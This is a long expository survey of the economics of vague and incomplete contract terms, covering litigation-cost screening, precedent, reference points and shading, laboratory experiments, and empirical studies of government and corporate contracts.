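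### Testing the argument

The screen fails if litigation is too cheap. In the investment example, a seller who neglected her business would sue if it cost her less than 24. Suppose a suit cost each side 10. If the buyer fought it, he would expect to lose 30, from a 40 percent chance of overpaying by 50 plus his own costs. He would rather settle by paying 80 for a company worth 50. The seller would then make 80 by neglecting the business and only 60 by investing. Scott and Triantis recommend cheaper dispute resolution to make vague terms more affordable, but here it would make the clause useless.

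The parties could change what the seller can win so that only a careful seller would sue. Choi and Triantis suggest a reverse break-up fee, a fixed sum that the buyer pays for leaving the deal without a valid excuse. If the fee were 20 and the court could not order the buyer to close, suing would bring a neglectful seller 8 on average and a careful one 12. If suing cost 10, only the careful seller would do it.

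The first example has a more serious weakness because it assumes that courts will order the buyer to complete the purchase. Winning is then worth 60 to a neglectful seller, who hands over a company worth 40 to her, but only 20 to a careful seller, whose company is still worth 80. After allowing for their chances in court, the neglectful seller expects to gain 24 and the careful one 12. So as litigation becomes more expensive, the careful seller gives up first, even though she has the better claim.

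At a cost of 25, neither of them would sue, so the clause in this example doesn't separate good claims from bad ones. It just lets the buyer leave. A contract that let him leave for any reason would have given the seller the same incentive, 60 if she invested and 50 if she did not. Choi and Triantis object to such a right in general because a buyer could use it whenever the market turned against him, but their example has no market risk. The signalling example has the same problem, since the owner of a sound company would expect to win only 0.6 × 30 = 18 by suing.

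In a footnote, they acknowledge that even an undamaged seller could not credibly threaten to sue in the investment example, and they suggest adding a break-up fee of 60. Both kinds of seller would then have the same amount at stake. A careful seller would expect to win 36 and a neglectful one 24, so a litigation cost between those figures would deter only the neglectful seller from suing. The fee makes the argument much stronger.

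The fee also matters if the seller does not hold all the bargaining power. Suppose the buyer makes the final offer after signing. Without a fee, he can threaten to leave and then offer the careful seller 80, the least she would accept. She has spent 40, so she is left with 40, the same as if she had neglected the business. With a fee of 60, a careful seller who refused his offer could keep a company worth 80 and expect to gain 11 by suing. The buyer would have to offer her at least 91, leaving her 51 after the investment. If they split the gains from renegotiation evenly, she would also invest without the fee, though the advantage would fall from 10 to 5.

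Choi and Triantis assume that a suit costs the same whether or not the claim is good, and note that their argument depends on this being at least roughly true. If it cost a neglectful seller only 20 to present her case, she would sue. The timing of the costs matters too. Suppose she pays 5 to file the claim and 20 more if it goes to trial. Once she has filed, the trial is worth 24 to her and costs only 20, so her threat to go to trial is credible. If she still makes the final offer, she can demand a settlement far larger than the 5 she spent on filing. The screen works best when a claimant must spend most of the cost of suing before the other side has any reason to settle.

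The parties can also adjust these costs. If the loser has to pay both sides' expenses, bad claims become riskier and good ones safer. With 60 at stake and costs of 21 a side, under the usual American practice, where each side pays its own lawyers, a neglectful seller would gain 3 on average by suing and a careful seller would gain 15. If the loser paid for both, the neglectful seller would lose 1.2 on average and the careful seller would gain 19.2.

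The vague clause also has only a narrow advantage over numerical triggers in this example. At a price of 100, a trigger that was right 80 percent of the time would have given the seller enough reason to invest, so parties who had one would not have needed the vague clause. The 75 percent trigger would have worked too if the investment had cost 35 instead of 40.

Lawsuits actually happen in Choi and Triantis's third example, which is about whether the parties can call off a deal that no longer makes sense. There is a 75 percent chance of a shock that reduces the company's value to the buyer from 100 to nothing, but its value to the seller only from 60 to 50. Only the seller knows whether the shock has happened. The agreed price is 84, and a suit costs each side 15. The seller expects to win 14.4 by suing if the company is undamaged and 13.6 if it is damaged. Both amounts are less than the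 cost of suing, so the seller wouldn't sue just to get a judgment in either case. But a small chance of a favourable settlement is enough to make the seller of an undamaged company sue, while the seller of a damaged one still would not.

The buyer can accept only about 5 percent of the seller's settlement offers, because damaged sellers would start suing if he accepted more. Most suits therefore go to judgment, and the court wrongly releases the buyer in 40 percent of them. The average waste, counting legal costs and lost sales, is 11.3 under the vague clause and 11.88 under a trigger that is 75 percent accurate. The vague clause would lose this advantage if litigation cost each side a little over 16 instead of 15, with everything else unchanged. If the seller had to spend 10 on her case before the buyer spent anything, and the two could negotiate at that point, the waste under the vague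 clause would fall to 6.3.

Choi and Triantis claim only that vagueness can help in this way. They mention other remedies, such as tying part of the price to the company's later earnings, but do not compare them with a vague MAC clause. Their examples explain why well-advised parties might reject a cheap and fairly accurate number, but do not show that real parties do so for that reason.

A more recent model casts doubt on the idea that back-end costs explain vagueness. In *Contractibility Design*, Corrao, Flynn and Sastry (2025) study a buyer who must decide how finely a contract should distinguish levels of performance. She makes every distinction if the only costs arise later, when she has to produce evidence, but uses a limited number of broad categories if drafting has even a small cost. Once the categories are narrow, halving their width cuts the benefit of another distinction to about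 an eighth but its drafting cost only to about a quarter, so at some point further detail is no longer worth writing.

They also derive a limit on the number of categories. This limit doesn't rise with the stakes, which might explain why billion-dollar contracts can be as vague as small ones. But these categories are broad rather than vague in the sense of leaving a court to decide what they cover, and the model has no claimants deciding whether a lawsuit is worth its cost, so it doesn't contradict the screening argument. It does make drafting costs a more plausible explanation for vagueness in large deals than Choi and Triantis allow, but it doesn't explain why parties would omit a single threshold they could write in one sentence.

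### Vague terms and precedent

Vague terms can be useful even if litigation costs nothing. Gennaioli and Ponzetto (2017), in *Optimally Vague Contracts and the Law*, study a contract between a principal, who pays for a service, and an agent, such as a distributor or franchisee, who provides it. The harder the agent works, the more likely the service is to be good, but a court cannot observe his effort or the quality of the result, so it has to rely on proxies. Good work looks good by every proxy, but only the more informative proxies reveal bad work.

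Judges must consider any proxy that an earlier court has used. Each side can also search for one new piece of evidence, which it may hide but cannot fake. Some judges favour the principal and others the agent, and a biased judge may ignore new evidence that helps the other side. The contract can limit the court to the established proxies, or use vague wording that lets it also consider new evidence.

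Gennaioli and Ponzetto prove that the vague contract is better in their model even when many judges are biased. Under it, the agent receives a fixed payment only if the established proxies look good, he produces new evidence of good work, and the court accepts no evidence of bad work. These conditions make it harder for an agent who did a bad job to collect, but they also leave some good work unpaid, because the agent may find no new evidence or may face a judge who ignores it. The parties make up for this by raising the payment.

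An invented example shows why this can be worthwhile. Suppose that under the established proxies alone, good work always earns a payment of 100 dollars and bad work earns it half the time. The agent expects 50 dollars more for good work than for bad. With new evidence, good work earns the payment 60 percent of the time and bad work 15 percent. If the parties raise the payment to 111 dollars, the agent expects about 67 dollars for good work and 17 for bad. The difference is still 50 dollars, so his incentive is the same, but the principal pays about 33 dollars less on average, whether the work is good or bad.

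If every judge favoured the principal, no court would accept an agent's new evidence of good work, and raising the payment could not help. The parties should then put the burden of proof on the principal, so that the agent is paid unless she proves the work was bad. Judges biased in her favour will readily accept evidence of bad work, so the contract can still use it. The same arrangement can be best under less extreme bias if the size of the payment is limited.

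As Scott and Triantis noted of *Bloor*, later parties also benefit from precedents they did not pay for. In the model, as precedents accumulate, courts get better at recognising bad work, biased judges have less influence, and parties need less skill at finding evidence. Parties with good lawyers use the vague terms first, and others follow once the case law is clearer. Gennaioli and Ponzetto therefore describe vague contracts as a public good.

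Gennaioli and Ponzetto point out that later courts followed *Bloor* in comparing a distributor with other firms in its industry. They also discuss franchising, in which the franchisor supplies a whole business model and needs to control how others use it. In *Dayan v. McDonald's Corp.* (1984), an Illinois court upheld McDonald's right to end a Paris franchise that had failed to meet the company's quality standards, and clarified what evidence would count. They argue that such decisions helped franchising spread to other companies, and cite a study which found that the same international hotel chain was less likely to franchise in countries with weaker legal institutions.

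These examples fit the model but don't test it. Franchising had many other reasons to grow. The hotel study suggests that good courts matter, but it doesn't show that earlier vague contracts made them good. In the model, precedent can only improve because judges may ignore evidence but never misread it. Real courts have been less consistent, and have treated "best efforts" in different ways.

The model also relies on disputes reaching judgment. Gennaioli and Ponzetto assume that litigation is free and that the parties always go to court, and they acknowledge that precedent would grow more slowly if parties were reluctant to litigate. In Choi and Triantis's first two examples, the vague clause works without anyone suing, so it would produce no precedents.

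## Can spelling out a detail make a deal worse?

Parties often leave out terms that would take only a sentence to write and be easy to prove. *More Is Less* (Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart, 2024) gives several examples. Most contracts state a price, but many don't state what a party owes for breaking the agreement. Few employers tie wages to share prices or unemployment in their industry, although this might avoid some layoffs. Many debt contracts in force in 2008 didn't adjust for the state of the economy, and few contracts in 2020 provided for a pandemic.

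Drafting costs are a weak explanation for omissions like these. Economists have proposed several others, most of which would apply even if writing a clause cost nothing.

### Bad news and fine print

Asking for a term can reveal something about the person who asks. Rasmusen (2001), in *Explaining Incomplete Contracts as the Result of Contract-Reading Costs*, gives the example of a professional athlete who wants extra health insurance. His employer may conclude, rightly or wrongly, that he is unwell, and offer a lower salary. Similarly, a manufacturer that asks a supplier to guarantee a minimum monthly quantity may seem to have no other source, and the supplier may raise the price. Both might do better to say nothing and go without the term. (In Choi and Triantis's signalling example the news is good, and the owner of a sound company gains by offering a clause.)

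Spier (1992), in *Incomplete Contracts and Signaling*, modelled a principal who knows something the agent does not. She showed that principals can signal their type by leaving terms out, and that private information makes contracts less complete. Her result requires that terms cost something to draft or enforce.

Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart think this requirement is a weakness. They argue that without a writing cost, private information usually distorts a term rather than removing it. In the standard economic model of insurance, low-risk customers accept partial cover to distinguish themselves from high-risk customers, but they still buy some. Likewise, if an employer proposes tying wages to an index, workers may suspect that the employer already expects the index to fall. That is a reason to make wages vary only a little with the index, but not to drop the link. They mention one model, by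 Barney Hartman-Glaser and Benjamin Hébert, in which terms disappear without any writing cost because people are unsure how good the index is.

Private information and a modest drafting cost can together keep a term out of a contract, as an invented example shows. Suppose full injury cover is worth 1,000 dollars to a healthy athlete after paying for it, and the clause costs him 400 dollars to negotiate. If the team knew he was healthy, he would ask for the clause and gain 600 dollars. But if the team can't tell, he may have to settle for cover so limited that an unhealthy athlete would not imitate him. If the limited cover is worth only 300 dollars to him, he is better off with no clause, though he would have taken the limited cover if drafting were free.

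Rasmusen's own explanation is that a clause can take little effort to write but a lot of effort to read. In one of his examples, Smith has sold a load of lumber to Jones and offers to deliver it for another 50 dollars. Jones saves 30 dollars by accepting if he would otherwise pay someone else 80, but loses 20 if he could hire someone for 30. Smith profits from the delivery in both cases, so Jones can learn very little from the offer alone.

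Suppose Jones thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the offer is good for him, and finding out would take 10 dollars' worth of his time. He would lose an average of 5 dollars by accepting without checking, or 1 dollar by checking first. So he refuses, although the delivery might have benefited both of them. The same problem arises when a company selling one of its divisions asks to add a clause about buying back some of the output. The buyer may reject a useful clause because it would take too long to check it for a catch, and a seller who expects this won't propose it.

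### Keeping a reward in reserve

Parties may also leave a term out because one of them can use the open point to influence the other's behaviour. Bernheim and Whinston (1998), in *Incomplete Contracts and Strategic Ambiguity*, argue that when parties can't contract on some part of performance, they may do better to leave open other parts that they could easily specify. Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart illustrate this with a buyer and seller who fix the price but not the quantity. A court could count the units but couldn't judge their quality. The buyer wants more units if the quality is good, so the seller has a reason to keep it high.

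Suppose a buyer pays 10 dollars a unit, and the seller can make good units for 7 dollars each or poor ones for 6. If the contract requires 100 units, the seller earns 300 dollars from good units and 400 from poor ones, so she makes poor ones. Now suppose the contract leaves the quantity open, and the buyer can judge the quality before deciding how much to order. If he would order 150 good units but only 50 poor ones, the seller earns 450 dollars from good units and 200 from poor ones, so she makes good ones.

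The buyer orders the amount he wants, so he doesn't have to carry out a threat that would hurt him. But this won't work if he discovers the quality too late, or if he needs 100 units however bad they are. The open quantity also exposes the seller to a fall in demand unrelated to her work.

Rasmusen summarises a related argument about pay by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. If an employer pays a salesman according to his sales, the salesman will spend no time helping his colleagues, because the employer cannot observe that help. It may therefore be better not to pay him by sales, even though sales are easy to measure.

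An explicit term can also help one party exploit the other. Bolton quotes the economist Benjamin Klein, who pointed out that a party can do this by having a court enforce the contract's written terms. Klein counted this as one of the costs of specifying more.

### A clause for one event can start an argument about another

Hart and the economist John Moore proposed in 2008 that a contract serves as a reference point for what each party feels entitled to. People who get less than this feel aggrieved and respond by shading, which means following the letter but not the spirit of the contract. A supplier might deliver on time but stop answering questions about installation. In the theory, shading hurts the other party without benefiting the person who does it.

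Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart use this idea to explain missing clauses. In their model, a buyer and a seller sign a contract in a competitive market and then depend on each other. The buyer always wants a basic widget and sometimes also needs an add-on. The table lists three situations in which the add-on is worth more than it costs. The figures come from their numerical example, with 10 filled in for a cost they leave unspecified.

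| Situation | Value of add-on to buyer | Cost to seller | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 14 | 10 | 4 |
| 3 | 50 | 40 | 10 |

The buyer and seller can see which situation they are in. A court can tell only whether one of situations 1 and 2 has occurred, not which one. Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart use "event E" to mean that either of these two situations has occurred. The parties can therefore write a clause about event E but not about situation 3.

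Suppose first that they leave the add-on out of the contract and negotiate whenever the buyer needs it. In situation 3 they have a gain of 10 to divide. If both think an equal split is fair, they immediately agree on a price of 45.

Now suppose they include a clause requiring the seller to supply the add-on in event E for an extra 10. They no longer have anything to negotiate in situations 1 and 2. But in situation 3, the seller can point out that the clause would have given her the whole gain of 4 in situation 1. The gain is now larger by 6, so she claims the same 4 plus half of the additional 6, for a total of 7 and a price of 47. The buyer points to situation 2, where the clause price would have covered only her cost. He thinks she should get only half of the additional 6, for a price of 43.

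They are now 4 apart, although both still believe in dividing gains equally. Changing the price in the clause would not help, because the gap in situation 3 is 4 for any clause price between 8 and 12 and larger for any other. If they compromise on 45, each gets 2 less than they felt entitled to, and both shade.

The model also allows for people who want more than half. Each side feels entitled to a share $\tfrac{1}{2}(1+\beta)$ of the gain, where $\beta$ is at least 0 and less than 1. If $\beta$ is 0.2, for example, both sides claim 60 percent, so their claims add up to 20 percent more than there is to divide. An aggrieved party reduces the other's payoff by a fraction $\theta$ of his or her own shortfall. When the contract has no clause about the add-on, the total loss from shading over a gain of $G$ is

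$$\theta \beta G$$

The next table shows how far apart the two sides are with and without the clause. The loss from shading is $\theta$ times each figure.

| Share each side claims | No clause, event E | No clause, situation 3 | Clause, event E | Clause, situation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 60 percent | 0.8 | 2 | 0 | 5.2 |
| 90 percent | 3.2 | 8 | 0 | 8.8 |

If event E and situation 3 are equally likely, the parties should leave the clause out when each claims 50 or 60 percent and include it when each claims 90. The two contracts are equally good when each claims 75 percent. If situation 3 is three times as likely as event E, the break-even point rises to 87.5 percent. People who each want almost everything will quarrel badly in situation 3 anyway, so the clause can hardly make matters worse there, and it prevents a quarrel in event E.

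The clause causes trouble in this example because event E covers two situations. If a court could identify situation 1 by itself, the parties could set a price of 8, which divides the gain equally. Neither side could then use the clause to demand more in situation 3.

Even a precise clause can do harm if it covers a case with a much larger gain than the one the parties later negotiate. Suppose the clause covers only situation 3, at a price of 45, and the parties later have to negotiate in situation 1. They have 6 less to divide than in situation 3, and each thinks the other should bear most of the reduction. If each claims a 60 percent split in its own favor, they are 1.2 apart, compared with 0.8 without the clause. Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart show that a precise clause has this effect when the gain in the case it omits is less than half the gain in the case it covers.

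They suggest that this may be why acquisition agreements refer to a "material adverse change" without listing specific ones. A list would give each side examples to argue from when something else went wrong. This could also explain why dealmakers leave out the one-sentence earnings threshold that puzzled Choi and Triantis. But the contract that does best in the model is incomplete rather than vague. It makes a precise promise always to trade the basic widget and leaves out the add-on. The model also has no court, so it omits the cost of arguing over what "material" means.

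The result depends on each side choosing the comparison that favours it most. Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart argue that people who agree on an equal split can still disagree about the right comparison. Suppose a contract excuses a seller if a certain event occurs, and a similar event occurs instead. The seller argues that she should be excused because the events are so alike. The buyer answers that she should perform because the parties named the first event and not the second. Neither has to be insincere or greedy to argue this way.

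Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart's theory and the signalling theory predict different things about long relationships. The signalling theory predicts more omissions early on, because a person has most reason to hide bad news from a stranger. Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart expect contracts to become less complete as the parties come to know and like each other, because the parties' views of a fair division should converge. But they admit they have no very good way of predicting whose views will be similar, which makes their theory hard to test on real contracts.

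### The cost of leaving a price open

The best experimental evidence on reference points counts against leaving terms open. Fehr, Hart and Zehnder (2011), in *Contracts as Reference Points*, ran 12 laboratory sessions with 328 students in Zurich. In each of 15 rounds, randomly matched groups of two buyers and two sellers traded anonymously. A normal product was worth 140 points to the buyer and a low-quality one 100. The low-quality product cost the seller 5 points more to make, so a seller who shaded by delivering it gained nothing except the satisfaction of punishing the buyer.

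Each buyer first chose a type of contract. A rigid contract fixed the price in advance, while a flexible one set a minimum and let the buyer later choose any price from that minimum to 140. The two sellers then competed in an auction that determined the fixed price or the minimum. After the auction, everyone learned the seller's cost of producing a normal product, which was 20 points with 80 percent probability and 80 points otherwise. The fixed price was always too low to cover the higher cost, so when the cost was 80, no trade took place under a rigid contract and each side received 10 points.

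If everyone had cared only about money, the sellers would never have shaded and the buyers would always have paid the lowest possible price. A buyer would then have earned 93 points on average from a flexible contract and 86 from a rigid one. The table shows what happened in the five main sessions.

| Outcome | Rigid contract | Flexible contract |
|---|---|---|
| Average price when cost was low | 40.7 | 51.1 |
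| Normal quality when cost was low | 94 percent | 75 percent |
| Normal quality when cost was high | No trade | 70 percent |
| Buyer's average payoff | 77.9 | 68.9 |
| Seller's average payoff | 18.1 | 27.2 |

Sellers delivered low quality more often under flexible contracts, although they earned more from them. A seller who received 40 points under a rigid contract rarely objected, but many who received about the same under a flexible contract delivered low quality, apparently because the buyer could have paid more. Most sellers had both types of contract, so the difference isn't simply due to different people choosing different contracts. Buyers noticed, and the share choosing rigid contracts rose from 38 percent in the first round to 56 percent in the last.

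Buyers earned less under the flexible contract, but the buyer and seller together earned about 96 points under either contract, because the extra trades when costs were high made up for the shading. With the same prices and quality, buyers would have earned more from flexible contracts if costs had been high slightly under half the time or more.

In two further sessions, Fehr and colleagues lowered the maximum price under the flexible contract from 140 to 95, which left only one possible price when costs were high. High-cost sellers then delivered normal quality 95 percent of the time instead of 70, even though they received slightly less money. So parties may avoid much of the resentment by narrowing the price range without fixing a single price for every case.

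In the remaining five sessions, a computer replaced the auction and drew prices at random from the earlier auction results. Under rigid contracts, sellers delivered normal quality in 84 percent of cases, down from 94 percent with the auction, although prices were similar. Sellers seem to have accepted a low fixed price more readily when they had competed for it. This matters for acquisitions and other deals that two companies negotiate without rival bidders, because a precise term may cause as much resentment as an open one if one side thinks it was unfair from the start. In *How Do Informal Agreements and Renegotiation Shape Contractual Reference Points?*, Fehr, Hart and Zehnder later found that the basic effect survived when the parties could make informal agreements and renegotiate.

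The experiment doesn't refute *More Is Less*, because in that paper the contract without the clause also fixes a single outcome, which the parties renegotiate if it no longer suits them. The experiment is more direct evidence of the risk in terms that leave a choice within the contract. But its flexible contract gave the buyer complete freedom above the minimum, whereas a vague term such as "a reasonable price" would let the seller complain to a court. Access to a court might reduce the resentment by limiting the buyer, or increase it by giving both sides more to argue about.

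### Trust and effort

In experiments on motivation, less detailed contracts often work better. Eileen Chou, Nir Halevy, Adam Galinsky and Keith Murnighan ran nine such experiments, and Chipman (2017) describes several that used an online labour market. In one, some workers agreed to work for "exactly 4.5 min" and to concentrate the whole time, while others agreed to work for "around 4.5 min". Across the experiments, people with more general contracts spent longer on their tasks, had more original ideas, cooperated more and were more likely to work for the same employer again. The researchers attribute this to a greater sense of autonomy.

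According to *Ask Less, Get More* (Briggs, 2017), workers with general contracts persisted longer than those with specific contracts or no contract. Halevy told Chipman that "specificity hurts" would be a completely wrong summary of the findings. He thinks detail is often useful in clauses that coordinate what the two sides expect, as opposed to clauses that control how people work. His example of excessive control is a 26-page Defense Department contract for pastry bakers that specified the number of chocolate chips in each cookie but didn't require the cookies to taste good.

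The wordings also differed in tone. An instruction to concentrate for the whole time suggests that the employer expects slacking, and workers may have reacted more to that distrust than to the precision. Also, "around 4.5 min" is not very vague.

Across three earlier studies, Chou, Halevy and Murnighan (2013), in *The Relational Costs of Complete Contracts*, varied how specific a contract was and how many clauses it had. They found that people treated a more complete contract as a signal about the relationship, and that such contracts reduced trust and cooperation. This resembles the athlete's problem, except that the other side draws its conclusion from the amount of detail rather than the subject of one clause.

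In 2006, Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld reported a similar reaction to minimum requirements. In their experiment, one player decided how much to give another, who could impose a minimum or leave the amount open. Many players gave less when they faced a minimum. Other researchers who repeated the experiment also found this reaction, but it was usually too rare or too mild to cancel the benefit of imposing the minimum.

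In a 2002 study described in Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Doing Away with Lawyers*, Deepak Malhotra and Murnighan examined what happens when a binding contract is removed. One player could keep 8 dollars or hand it to a partner, which tripled it to 24. The partner could then split the money equally or keep 20 dollars and return 4. Some players learned that their partner had chosen a binding contract for the first two rounds and then rejected it for the next two. All of these players handed over the money while they had the contract, but only about 40 percent did so afterwards. Among players who never had a contract, about 86 percent trusted their partner at the start, and their trust did not fall in the third round.

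Malhotra and Murnighan conclude that the contract kept people from learning to trust each other, because each attributed the other's good behaviour to the contract. But a partner who suddenly rejects a contract also gives the other person a reason for suspicion. Some of the fall from 100 to 40 percent may therefore be a reaction to the rejection rather than an effect of the earlier contract.

Several experiments suggest that unenforceable understandings can partly replace detailed terms. In *Are non-binding contracts really not worth the paper?* (2006), players traded more under non-binding contracts than when the contract bound some of them. Kessler and Leider (2011) found that an informal "handshake" agreement could substitute for weak enforceable restrictions. It was especially effective in games where one player's effort raised the return on the other's.

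The experiment in *Building an Equilibrium* compared pairs who agreed on general principles with pairs who agreed on specific rules. The pairs with principles performed better when circumstances changed. But the pairs chose which to use, so the result may partly reflect differences between people who prefer principles and people who prefer rules.

These results conflict in at least two places. Briggs reports that people persisted more with a general contract than with none, but in *The Hidden Cost of Contracts on Relationships and Performance*, merely having a contract led people to expect more conflict and cooperate less. The studies used different tasks and measures, so both findings could be right.

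The Zurich results also conflict with the online ones. Sellers in Zurich often punished buyers under a flexible contract, while online workers did more under a general one. This may be because the open term let the buyer decide how much the seller would earn in Zurich, but let the worker decide how to do the job online. A "best efforts" clause is closer to the online case, since the person performing decides first what to do, while a clause that lets one side set the other's price later is closer to Zurich. Neither experiment varied who held the choice, so this explanation still needs to be tested.

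### Students, online workers and companies

None of these experiments reproduces the negotiation of a commercial contract. The Zurich students earned an average of 59 Swiss francs, about 49 dollars, in a two-hour session. They could not choose whom to trade with or build a reputation, and they had no lawyers or court. The online workers received terms that someone else had written, so a worker who feels insulted by "exactly" is reacting to an instruction. A company's lawyer, by contrast, expects detailed drafts from the other side and may have proposed many of the clauses herself.

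Companies can still suffer from resentment, because the people who carry out a contract may do the minimum if they think the other side has cheated them. But those people may never have read the contract, and the lawyers who bargained over its wording have usually moved on to other deals. Managers' reports are also less negative than the laboratory results. WashU's *Empirical research shows contracts form the basis for trust in business relationships* describes a survey of senior managers by Laura Poppo and Todd Zenger, which suggested that contracts help to generate trust. A survey can't easily separate cause from effect, since companies that already trust each other may be more willing to invest in a careful contract.

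## Do lawyers and companies choose vague terms for these reasons?

If parties leave terms open to save money overall, they should do it more when the future is hard to foresee, because a detailed term would then be expensive to write and likely to fit badly. They should do it less when they expect trouble from the other side, since an open term could lead to expensive disputes. Economists have looked for this pattern in contracts that governments and companies have signed.

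### Jet engines and road paving

Crocker and Reynolds (1993) tested the prediction in *The Efficiency of Incomplete Contracts*, using the pricing terms in the US Air Force's engine contracts. They concluded that the parties chose how complete to make their contracts so as to minimise the total cost of the exchange.

Reynolds's doctoral thesis, *Relational Contract* (1989), which Crocker supervised, gives more detail about this kind of test. Reynolds took 44 observations from 13 contracts in which the Air Force bought one type of engine from two manufacturers. He measured how firmly each contract fixed the price at the outset. For example, a fixed-price contract sets the price at signing, while a "not-to-exceed" contract sets a ceiling and leaves the actual price for later.

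He then compared this measure with the time until performance, the number of proposed engineering changes (a sign of unsettled technology) and the manufacturer's record of litigated disputes. The parties left the price looser when performance was further off and the technology less certain, and fixed it more tightly when the manufacturer had a worse record. Three statistical methods gave similar results.

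Reynolds compares the Air Force to a family choosing between two builders who do equally good work. The family can leave the price of later changes open if the builder is known for charging fairly, but it will want a written procedure for changes if the builder is known for overcharging customers who change their minds.

The sample is small, and observations from the same contract are not independent. With only two manufacturers, it is also hard to separate the effect of reputation from other differences between the firms. Reverse causation, however, would work against the pattern the theory predicts. If loose contracts led to more litigation, firms with many disputes would tend to have loose contracts, and Reynolds found the opposite.

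Reynolds reports similar evidence from long-term natural gas contracts. Crocker and another economist, Scott Masten, found that the longer a contract ran, the more likely the parties were to renegotiate the price instead of adjusting it by a set method. But in both industries the parties left a price to settle between themselves later, rather than a phrase like "reasonable efforts" for a court to interpret. These studies therefore test the theory's account of incomplete contracts more directly than its account of vague ones.

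*Bidding for Incomplete Contracts*, by Patrick Bajari, Stephanie Houghton and Steven Tadelis (2014), estimates the back-end cost of incompleteness in California highway paving contracts. The state lists the estimated quantity of each item, contractors bid a price per unit, and the two sides renegotiate if the job turns out to require something different. Contractors who expect disruption and haggling raise their bids to cover the cost. The adaptation costs estimated from these bids make up 7.5 to 14 percent of the winning bid, far more than the contractors' profit from market power and private information.

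On a $2 million job, that is $150,000 to $280,000, most of it incurred without a lawsuit. A company that counted only lawsuits as back-end costs would therefore badly underestimate the cost of an incomplete contract.

More careful planning by the state might not have saved money. Suppose extra engineering work cost 3 percent of the bid. If it eliminated half the adaptation costs, it would save between 3.75 and 7 percent and be worth doing. If it eliminated only a quarter, it would save between about 1.9 and 3.5 percent and might not pay for itself. The estimate also doesn't measure the cost of vagueness, because the paving contracts gave exact quantities and the problems arose when those quantities were wrong.

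### What dealmakers say

Contract data can show when parties leave terms open, but not why. For *Collaborative Intent*, Hwang (2022) interviewed 24 people who lead negotiations inside companies. Twenty-one were current or former in-house lawyers, two worked in corporate development and one was a chief operating officer. Their employers ranged from a few hundred staff to tens of thousands, and more than half were technology, software or internet companies. She asked them to describe large, unusual deals.

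They described long negotiations within their own companies before and during the talks with the other side. At one company, the heads of about a dozen departments had to agree on a proposal before it reached the chief executive. One negotiator compared himself to a train conductor, taking the deal from station to station. Departments could also have conflicting aims. When one company was selling a division, the division's head argued so strongly for her own employees that a colleague suggested leaving her out of later calls.

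Vague wording helped get a deal through this process. One general counsel told Hwang that his company sometimes leaves a point vague because that makes everyone comfortable with the contract. "The punt is the move," he said. He added that they sometimes use a standard because they can't work out exactly where to draw a line.

Other interviewees wanted vague terms to give their own side more room. A lawyer at a software company said the company tries to make its uptime promises vague, with as many exceptions as possible. The general counsel of a company that owns car dealerships described a government customer that wanted its vehicles serviced within three days. She changed this to three days "subject to parts availability and factors beyond our control". At a company that runs concert venues, the maintenance team objected to a promise to clean "immediately" and asked for "as soon as practicable".

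Internal pressure can also make contracts more precise. Technical staff at one company supplied detailed definitions of terms such as "chemical synthesis". At another, the main contract had only three sentences about launching a joint website, but it incorporated a 60-page technical agreement. A contract may be precise in one place and vague in another because different departments worked on each part.

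Hwang presents this as an explanation that the cost-balancing theory overlooks, but getting twelve departments to agree on a number is a front-end cost that a vague phrase avoids. The general counsel's "punt" fits the theory quite well if front-end costs include the time spent negotiating inside each company. The wish for wiggle room is harder to fit, because a vague promise that helps the service department may leave the two companies jointly worse off.

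Hwang found her interviewees by asking each one to suggest others, so they may share habits and opinions. Only a few of the remarks she quotes are about vagueness, and none of those explains the wording of a material adverse change clause. The remarks show that dealmakers sometimes knowingly choose vague terms for reasons other than legal fees, but they don't show how common each reason is.

### Can anyone do the calculation?

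Thomas's objection is more basic. He argues that practising lawyers hardly know the cost-balancing model exists, that it misdescribes how they negotiate, and that they couldn't use it if they tried. Popular drafting textbooks don't recommend weighing front-end against back-end costs, and many tell lawyers to be precise. George Triantis, who helped develop the theory, has written that he was surprised by how little even prominent deal lawyers think ahead to later consequences.

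Thomas thinks each side looks for the wording that is best for itself, whereas in the standard model the two sides look for the wording with the lowest combined cost. His example is a busy consultant who plans to put little work into a project. The consultant would rather promise "commercially reasonable efforts" than a list of specific tasks, because a court might mistakenly decide that his efforts were good enough.

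Suppose that under the vague term there is a 20 percent chance of a lawsuit over 100,000 dollars in damages and, if there is a lawsuit, a 30 percent chance that the court wrongly excuses the consultant. The possible mistake is worth 6,000 dollars to the consultant and costs the client the same amount, so it cancels out in their joint total. If the vague term also saved each side 1,000 dollars in drafting, it would look better for the pair, but the client would be 5,000 dollars worse off.

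The client could accept the vague term in return for a lower fee. But in many deals the businesspeople agree on the price before the lawyers draft the wording, and the consultant won't say that he plans to cut corners. The client may therefore accept "reasonable efforts" without realising what it will cost.

Self-interest can also make a vague term take more work than a precise one, contrary to the usual assumption. If the client can copy a suitable list of tasks from an earlier contract, the precise version takes almost no work to write, but the consultant may spend days arguing for the vague phrase.

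His other main objection is that nobody can supply the numbers. For each possible wording, a party would have to estimate the chance of a dispute, the chance that it reaches court, the cost at each stage, and the chance and size of a judicial mistake. It would also have to guess the timing, since at a 5 percent discount rate a 100,000-dollar lawsuit ten years away costs only about 61,000 dollars in today's money. Much of this depends on events unrelated to the wording, such as a change in the market or in either company's management.

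The rate of contract disputes is uncertain. Thomas cites a survey of 75 lawyers and 17 clients, who said that about 2 percent of contracts end in litigation. A survey of 1,786 organisations found that about 9 percent of contracts run into a significant claim or dispute, but that fewer than 0.1 percent lead to a formal dispute.

The difference matters to the supply company deciding whether to spend 2,000 dollars on a page of exact duties. If a dispute costs 250,000 dollars and the page prevents four out of five disputes, the page saves an average of 4,000 dollars per contract at a dispute rate of 2 percent, but only 200 dollars at 0.1 percent. Neither survey gives a dispute rate for any particular clause.

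The company could pay a litigator or an actuary for a better estimate, but their fees would add to the front-end cost. If the better wording saved only 1,200 dollars, a few hours of advice could cost that much. Thomas draws on the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where people know the probabilities, and uncertainty, where they don't. He argues that a party facing uncertainty cannot calculate which wording is cheapest, and that it would be irrational to spend money trying.

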